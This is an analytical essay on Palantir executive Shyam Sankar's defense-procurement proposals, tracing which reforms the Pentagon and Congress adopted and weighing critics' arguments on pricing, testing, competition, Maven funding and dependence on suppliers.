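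In August 2025 the Pentagon abolished the process through which the Joint Staff had approved the services' requirements. On 7 November Hegseth followed with a general overhaul, replacing program executive officers, who oversaw groups of related programs, with portfolio acquisition executives. The new executives have more power to trade cost against speed and performance and to shift money between their programs, and they are supposed to stay in their posts longer. Sankar had asked for nearly all of this in his theses on people and budgets.

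Congress wrote part of the overhaul into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The law put portfolio acquisition executives into statute. Much of its language on commercial buying came from the FoRGED Act, and much of its language on requirements came from the SPEED Act. The final law also raised from $2.5 million to $10 million the contract value at which suppliers must provide certified cost or pricing data, and it exempted "nontraditional" defense contractors from several accounting and pricing rules.

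That last exemption is more valuable to Palantir than the word "nontraditional" suggests. A nontraditional contractor is, roughly, a company that has not recently performed a contract under the full federal cost accounting standards. Neither size nor commercial sales count against a company, so a firm that sells only commercial products can remain nontraditional however large it grows. Senator Jack Reed had remarked to Sankar at the hearing that many of these companies were by now simply defense contractors.

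| Sankar's request | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the commercial preference | Executive orders of April 2025; 2026 authorization act | Adopted, with uneven compliance |
| Use cost-plus only as a last resort | CSOs and OTAs as the default for software | Partly adopted; no general ban |
| Simplify security accreditation | Software Fast Track, a Pentagon program begun in 2025 | Under way |
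| Keep managers in post longer | November 2025 overhaul | Ordered |
| Pay for more Maven users | Larger contract; request for fiscal 2027 | Largely adopted |
| Give combatant commands 5% of the budget | None | Not adopted |
| Make program offices compete | None; the overhaul seeks rival suppliers instead | Not adopted |

### The two ideas that failed

Neither of Sankar's core suggestions was adopted in the form he wanted. The November overhaul calls for at least two qualified sources for critical parts of a program through initial production. This promotes competition between sellers, which the Pentagon has favored for decades, at least in principle. Sankar argued for competition between buyers, and the overhaul moves away from that by making one executive responsible for each portfolio.

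The combatant commands did not get a general budget of their own either. When the Pentagon abolished the old requirements process, it planned a reserve fund for urgent joint problems, but senior officials in Washington decide how to spend it. Nathan Diller, a manufacturing executive who testified with Sankar, had helped write a report that went further and recommended specific funds for the commands. He told the senators that House appropriators had already added $220 million in flexible money for a Pentagon innovation office to field equipment the commands needed. At the same hearing, James Geurts, the former special operations buyer, warned that commands with buying power would start many projects and that the Pentagon is bad at stopping the ones that do not work.

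With Maven, policy has gone the other way. Sankar told Senator Jim Banks that Maven succeeded because of demand from field headquarters, including the commands for the Middle East and Europe, rather than from the services. In 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a program of record. AllMind AI's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system, memo says* reports that he gave oversight to the Pentagon's central AI office and future contracting to the Army. Maven thus became a single official program bought through a service, which Sankar had complained about in other companies' products. At the hearing he had told senators that when Palantir started out, the people running existing programs of record felt more threatened by it than the primes did, and start-ups with better ideas than Maven may soon face the same resistance.

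### Maven's funding

Sankar's most practical request has been very successful. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on its Maven contract with Palantir by $795 million, to almost $1.3 billion. The limit is the most the Pentagon may spend under the contract, and actual spending may be lower. According to Legis1, Senator Edward Markey and two colleagues cited both figures the next month when they demanded answers from Palantir about its government data work.

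For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to give more of its staff access to Maven, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026). Sankar had requested almost exactly this in testimony two years earlier. But tens of thousands of people already used the system when he testified, and commanders who rely on a product have their own reasons to ask for more, so his testimony may not explain the Pentagon's request.

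Maven is only part of Palantir's growth. In August 2025 the Army merged 75 contracts into one ten-year agreement with the company worth up to $10 billion, according to Axios' *Palantir's $10 billion Army contract continues its D.C. win streak* (2025). Palantir's revenue from the whole US government reached $953 million in the third quarter of 2026, so its lobbying costs are tiny compared with what it stands to gain.

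### Whose ideas were they?

Most of the measures the government adopted predate Sankar's essay. The commercial preference dates from 1994. The Section 809 panel, a group of experts that Congress created to simplify defense buying, recommended in its 2018 and 2019 reports that the Pentagon manage portfolios instead of single programs and make commercial buying easier. Bill Greenwalt, a former Senate staff member and Pentagon official, and Dan Patt argued in *Competing in Time* (2021) that the Pentagon had neglected speed and needed a more flexible budget. The budget commission had argued for flexible funding before Sankar endorsed it.

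Wicker's plan doesn't look like Palantir's work either. "The Defense Reformation" came out weeks before his white paper and could have had some influence, but a bill that broad takes far longer to prepare. Sankar told the committee that he had been "fist pumping in the air" when he read the plan. That sounds like a reaction to an ally's proposal, but it doesn't rule out earlier conversations between Palantir and Wicker's staff, and lobbying reports would not show what they discussed.

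Which proposals the government adopted is better evidence of Palantir's influence than the dates are. It adopted the ones that had many supporters and passed over the two that Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, cared about most, which is not what one would expect if Palantir had been steering the reforms. But the company may have cared more about commercial buying than Sankar's ranking implies, since that is where its revenue comes from. It may also have influenced the reforms by making old ideas popular. Few commission reports get the reception that the essay got at the hearing, where several senators praised it, including Tim Sheehy, who said he agreed with all of it, and Wicker had it printed in the record.

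Palantir most clearly influenced the rules by going to court. Its lawsuit led to the 2018 judgment, which bound the Army and set a precedent that any later bidder could use.

The clearest recent sign of favored access is Feinberg's "Funding Palantir" memo of August 2026. Two sources told DefenseScoop that the memo was influenced by Business Operators for National Defense (BOND), a program the Pentagon launched that February to place private-sector executives inside military procurement to find and remove delays. A Pentagon official replied that the department routinely issues such memos for many companies, but declined to name another that had received one through BOND. DefenseScoop did not report that any Palantir executive had taken part in the program, so the company may have benefited from BOND without shaping its advice.

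## Where critics disagree: price, testing, competition and dependence

Few of the critics defend the Pentagon's current buying system. In her New York Review of Books essay *The War Over Defense Tech*, Susannah Glickman (2025) agrees with Sankar that monopolies have stifled competition and that costs are out of control. Senator Reed also wants a faster system. But they object that the government adopted many of its rules after contractors overcharged it or officials wasted money, and that the companies calling for change stand to profit.

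In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025), Amos Toh and Julia Gledhill trace the rule on certified cost or pricing data to a 1962 law that Congress passed after repeated revelations of overcharging, mostly by defense firms. Toh is a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, and Gledhill studies military spending at the Stimson Center. They count more than 20 reports of overcharging since 1998 from the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal auditor. They believe delays and weak competition come more from a lack of price controls and testing than from an excess of them.

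Reed would match scrutiny to risk, with more for long, uncertain programs and less for existing products. He also warned at the hearing that cutting the Pentagon's civilian buyers would slow contracts down. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that contracting officers still have to decide which companies get the money, however much the 2025 overhaul changes the rules.

Like Sankar, the autonomous weapons maker Anduril has called for change, issuing a 7,000-word appeal, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* finds that Palantir and Anduril have increased their share of defense revenue faster than most comparable contractors, and that industry leaders increasingly help set policy on the technology they sell. These commercial interests are a reason to check Sankar's claims but not to dismiss them, since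 the established prime contractors have just as much interest in keeping the old rules.

Glickman also disputes Sankar's claim that difficult founders such as Jack Northrop and Glenn Martin were responsible for the victory of 1945. She credits the government, which took control of investment and production, made whiskey distillers divert 60% of their output to industrial alcohol, and built about 30% of the plant capacity that mobilization relied on. Pontiac, Sankar's example of what a commercial company can do in wartime, made its guns in that planned economy. Her account weakens his argument about founders but has little bearing on whether the Army should buy finished software.

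### Can the government judge a price without cost data?

Senator Elizabeth Warren told Sankar that she was "all for commercial buying." If anyone can find a product on Amazon, she said, the market has set a fair price. She objected that large contractors use the commercial exemption for products that have no such market.

Warren's example was the engine of the Chinook, an Army transport helicopter. She said that Honeywell lobbied Congress to have the engine treated as commercial, and that the price then doubled. Toh and Gledhill also report the doubling. Neither account gives the two prices or their dates, so readers can't tell how much of the rise came from inflation, smaller orders or changes to the engine. Warren's point is that the Army would have the same difficulty without Honeywell's cost data.

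Fixing the price in advance would not have solved this, because a company that expects no rivals can set a high price from the start. GovCon Wire's *Honeywell Receives $476M Army Contract for Chinook Helicopter Engines* describes a firm-fixed-price contract for which the Army invited bids and received only one.

Sankar said he was not familiar with the case, but conceded that a "fake commercial item," with no real use outside government, does not give the taxpayer the benefit of a commercial market. He contrasted it with the early computer chip. He said the Apollo program and the Pentagon made up 96% of the market for integrated circuits in the late 1960s, but Intel's co-founder Robert Noyce was aiming at civilian buyers, and chips became thousands of times cheaper.

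The legal definition of "commercial" is looser than Sankar's. An item can qualify even if the government is its only customer, according to *Commercial Item Contracting Scam Continues*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). In 2012 the Pentagon proposed limiting the term to items that companies actually sell to the public in similar quantities, and industry has repeatedly defeated the idea. Sankar's concession points toward a similar limit, but his own example, Noyce's chips, would have failed the 2012 test because 96% of sales went to the government.

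When contracting officers lack certified data, they compare competing offers, look up what the government paid before, or analyze whatever other figures they can get. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2021) lists these methods in an audit of TransDigm, which sells aircraft parts. In an earlier audit, summarized in Inside Government Contracts' *When Compliance Is Not Enough* (2019), auditors found that the first two can fail. Some of TransDigm's prices appeared excessive from the first sale, so past prices were a poor guide. Comparing offers didn't help either, because rival bidders had to buy the parts from TransDigm before reselling them. The auditors concluded that analyzing costs was the most reliable method.

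Toh and Gledhill cite a finding of $20.8 million in excess profit on TransDigm's contracts from 2017 to 2019. In a response published by the DoD Office of Inspector General, the company objected that the auditors had counted real costs, such as federal taxes, as profit. That objection may lower the figure, but the other bidders still weren't independent.

Another audit better supports Sankar's argument. Boeing charged the Air Force more than 80 times the commercial price for a soap dispenser. Officials had not validated the data they used in the negotiation, and they could have caught the overcharge by looking up the commercial price.

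Sankar too recommended comparison with private customers when Senator Mazie Hirono asked in writing how the Pentagon could know it was getting the best price. He added performance and user satisfaction, but these measure whether a product is useful, and soldiers may be satisfied with software that is overpriced. The comparison ought to work for Palantir's standard platform, which has many private customers. It works less well for Maven. The Army's Maven licenses count as commercial, but Toh and Gledhill doubt that a system customized for classified information could ever be available to the public.

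Hirono then asked Sankar whether companies like Palantir would certify their costs. He replied that Palantir has no accounting system that could produce such data and that the law does not require one. This answers only part of the question, because certified data can also include invoices from recent comparable sales, as Toh and Gledhill point out. Palantir must have those. The Army would learn more from an invoice showing what an oil company pays for the same software than from a record of engineers' hours.

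Warren's other proposal came from an October 2024 inspector general's report, which recommended that companies notify contracting officers when a price rises 25% or more above the one proposed. Sankar supported the rule at the hearing and again in writing, where he said it was hard to imagine such an increase without extra work or a dramatic change in the market. But when Warren asked whether Palantir would report such increases voluntarily, he first deferred to his team and later declined, writing that it would be unfair unless competitors did the same and that partial reporting would give officials a skewed picture of the industry. The second reason is weak, because an official needs only Palantir's old and new prices to see an increase.

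The rule would be modest in any case. If each renewal set a new baseline, a supplier could raise its price by 24% three times, nearly doubling it, without reporting anything. A report also doesn't oblige anyone to explain the increase. In an older case described in POGO's *Unredacted Truth About Spare Parts Overcharges*, a contracting officer found 229 parts from the helicopter maker Bell whose prices had risen more than 25%. When the officer asked for data to support the prices, Bell refused to provide even uncertified cost data.

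Suppliers must certify their data on contracts above a certain value. Toh and Gledhill wanted to lower that threshold to $750,000, but Congress has since raised it to $10 million and loosened the rules for nontraditional contractors. They cite a 2022 GAO study which found that the vast majority of Pentagon contracts did not require certified data even before the change, so the requirement can hardly explain why the Pentagon buys slowly in general.

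### Testing in the field

Sankar would rather put a product into use early and improve it quickly than spend years perfecting it. He told the committee that Elon Musk learns more from a Starship rocket breaking up than from waiting for a perfect launch. He also wants the Pentagon to try rival products side by side, because he regards written bidding as a "fiction writing contest" from which it learns nothing about performance.

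Senator Elissa Slotkin answered that companies gamble with their investors' money, while the Pentagon gambles with the taxpayer's. Everybody knows at once when an uncrewed rocket explodes, but a commander whose software mistakes a house for a weapons store may find out only after the strike, or never. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The New Iron Triangle* argues that military AI is especially brittle because data that represent a real war are so hard to find. The advocacy group also cites the Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly forces, in which operators trusted the automation too much and lacked the training to intervene.

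Starship's flights were tests, so Sankar's example supports frequent, realistic testing by people who tolerate failure. This is compatible with much of what the critics want.

Toh and Gledhill want to keep developmental testing, which looks for design flaws early, separate from operational testing, which establishes whether a weapon works in combat conditions. The Senate's version of the 2026 defense authorization bill proposed an alternative pathway that would have blurred the two and relied heavily on companies to test their own products. It would also have let the Pentagon skip prototypes and go straight to large-scale production under some OTAs. These were still proposals when Toh and Gledhill wrote in October 2025, but Hegseth had already, without action by Congress, ordered large staff cuts at the office that oversees operational testing, and retired military leaders warned of more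 failures on the battlefield.

The Army's augmented-reality headset shows how a fast start can go wrong. Microsoft won the work in 2018 under an OTA worth up to $22 billion. Four years later, auditors found that officials had never set a minimum level of user acceptance, and warned that the Army could waste almost the whole sum. A congressman disclosed that most soldiers using the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. By 2025 the Army had spent $1.5 billion without selecting an effective prototype, and Anduril was taking over. Soldiers exposed the problem by using the product, as Sankar would expect, but their complaints did not force a decision because the Army had not defined what level of acceptance was good enough.

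A second case involves Palantir more closely. In a September 2025 memo, the Army's chief technology officer warned of a "very high risk" in a prototype battlefield network that Anduril was developing with partners including Palantir. The Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure, according to the memo, which Glickman quotes from a Reuters report. This was an early version, and the Army may have had the flaws fixed. But the two measures Sankar offered Warren for judging nontraditional contractors, speed and user satisfaction, would probably have missed them, since users can be happy with software that lets them see too much.

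The war in Ukraine is stronger evidence for Sankar's view. American drones proved fragile there and could not overcome Russian jamming, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Glickman cites, and Ukrainian troops have tended to prefer cheaper Chinese and homemade ones. Glickman rightly counts this against Silicon Valley's defense companies, but it also shows combat users finding out what works and changing suppliers, much as Sankar recommends. They could do so because small drones are cheap and easy to replace.

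### The "Funding Palantir" memo

In a memo of 4 August 2026, Feinberg ordered the Pentagon's acquisition chief and comptroller to provide up to $243.9 million for Palantir's work by the end of March 2027, and to look for ways to keep paying for it until the end of 2028. The $243.9 million is about nine times Palantir's share of CSO spending in fiscal 2025, which was 40% of the total.

Feinberg's stated reason was that Palantir was helping the Pentagon and its prime contractors understand delays in producing and maintaining critical munitions. DefenseScoop reported that he did not specify which products the money would buy or which budgets it would come from. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, noted that the memo also omits the justifications officials must give when they buy without competition.

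The Pentagon official who defended the memo called it a "planning directive." If so, it is not a contract, and the offices concerned could still write a justification or invite other bids before spending the money. But managers have little reason to look for another supplier when their superior has already named one.

The memo is hard to reconcile with thesis 1, which calls for rival buyers inside the government, because Feinberg, the Pentagon's second-highest official, chose one company's services for the whole department. It fits thesis 3 much better, since it moves money quickly toward an urgent need. Sankar wants both speed and rivalry, but they conflict in this case, and Palantir benefits from how Feinberg resolved the conflict.

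At the hearing, Sankar said he wants continuous competition, with a company winning today facing a better product next month. James Geurts, testifying beside him, complained that the Pentagon makes one big award and is stuck with it for 15 or 20 years. Palantir's ten-year Army agreement resembles what Geurts criticized, although the Army is not obliged to spend up to the agreement's $10 billion limit.

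Warren also asked about a group of technology companies that Palantir and Anduril were forming to bid for contracts together. Sankar wrote that the group "does not constrain the market or competition in any way." That is plausible where Anduril supplies the hardware and Palantir the software, but less plausible for a contract that each could have bid for alone.

### Leaving a supplier

Officials who worry about depending on Palantir fear vendor lock-in and the possibility that the company could switch off its software. Sankar's answer in thesis 16 is to rely on contract terms, and he dismisses talk of a wartime shut-off as an excuse for excluding commercial companies.

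Glickman replies that Palantir hosts its own closed-source code and can change or end the service, within the limits of its contracts and the government's ability to enforce them. A contract gives the Pentagon a strong legal claim, but a court may take weeks to act on it. Palantir's dependence on federal revenue probably protects the Pentagon better, because if the company cut off the Army in wartime, it would permanently lose the trust of its largest customer.

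Contracts do less to make it easier to leave Palantir. Eric Robinson, a lawyer and former Army officer whom Glickman quotes, recalled that in the 2010s Palantir recoded the data users put into its software so that they could not export it. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns an older product. Sankar writes that only the traditional weapons makers have ever tried to own the government's data. Both men could be right, because the Army can own its data and still be unable to export it in a form that other software can use.

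Georgetown Law's *A Practical Policy Agenda for the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* warns that faster buying can still leave the government dependent on a supplier: "A faster trap is still a trap." It recommends asking of every major purchase whether the government will keep credible alternatives for as long as it uses the system. Keeping them requires technical data, repair rights, modular interfaces (standard connections that let another company replace one part) and plans for a second supplier. Sankar told Warren he supports giving the military the technical data it needs for repairs, but said the question does not apply to most of Palantir's work because the company sells software as a service. For software, the equivalents would be documented interfaces and a complete export of the data, including the links and permissions users have added.

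The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 tested some of these arguments. Anthropic makes the Claude AI models, which Palantir had built into its military software. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon decided to stop using the models. In October Sankar said Anthropic's AI had been replaced.

The case shows that a commercial supplier may insist on limits the Pentagon will not accept. Contract terms cannot help when the two sides disagree about what those terms should be, so the Pentagon needed another supplier. The case doesn't confirm the fear that Sankar dismisses in thesis 16, because nobody switched anything off during a war.

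The switch was possible because several companies sell models that do similar work. A program sends a model text or images and gets an answer back, so engineers can connect a different model, though they have to rewrite instructions and check what mistakes the new model makes. This supports thesis 15, where Sankar recommends competing suppliers whose products work together. His statement leaves open how much the switch cost and whether the new models perform as well, and he has an interest in making the switch sound easy.

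Replacing Palantir would be harder than changing the models inside its platform, because the platform holds the connections to hundreds of data sources, the rules on who may see what, and the procedures that staff have learned to follow. Being able to change models easily also gives the Pentagon more reason to keep the platform. Officials could find out how dependent they are by moving one headquarters to a rival product while Palantir's is still running, and recording what it costs, how long it takes and what gets lost.
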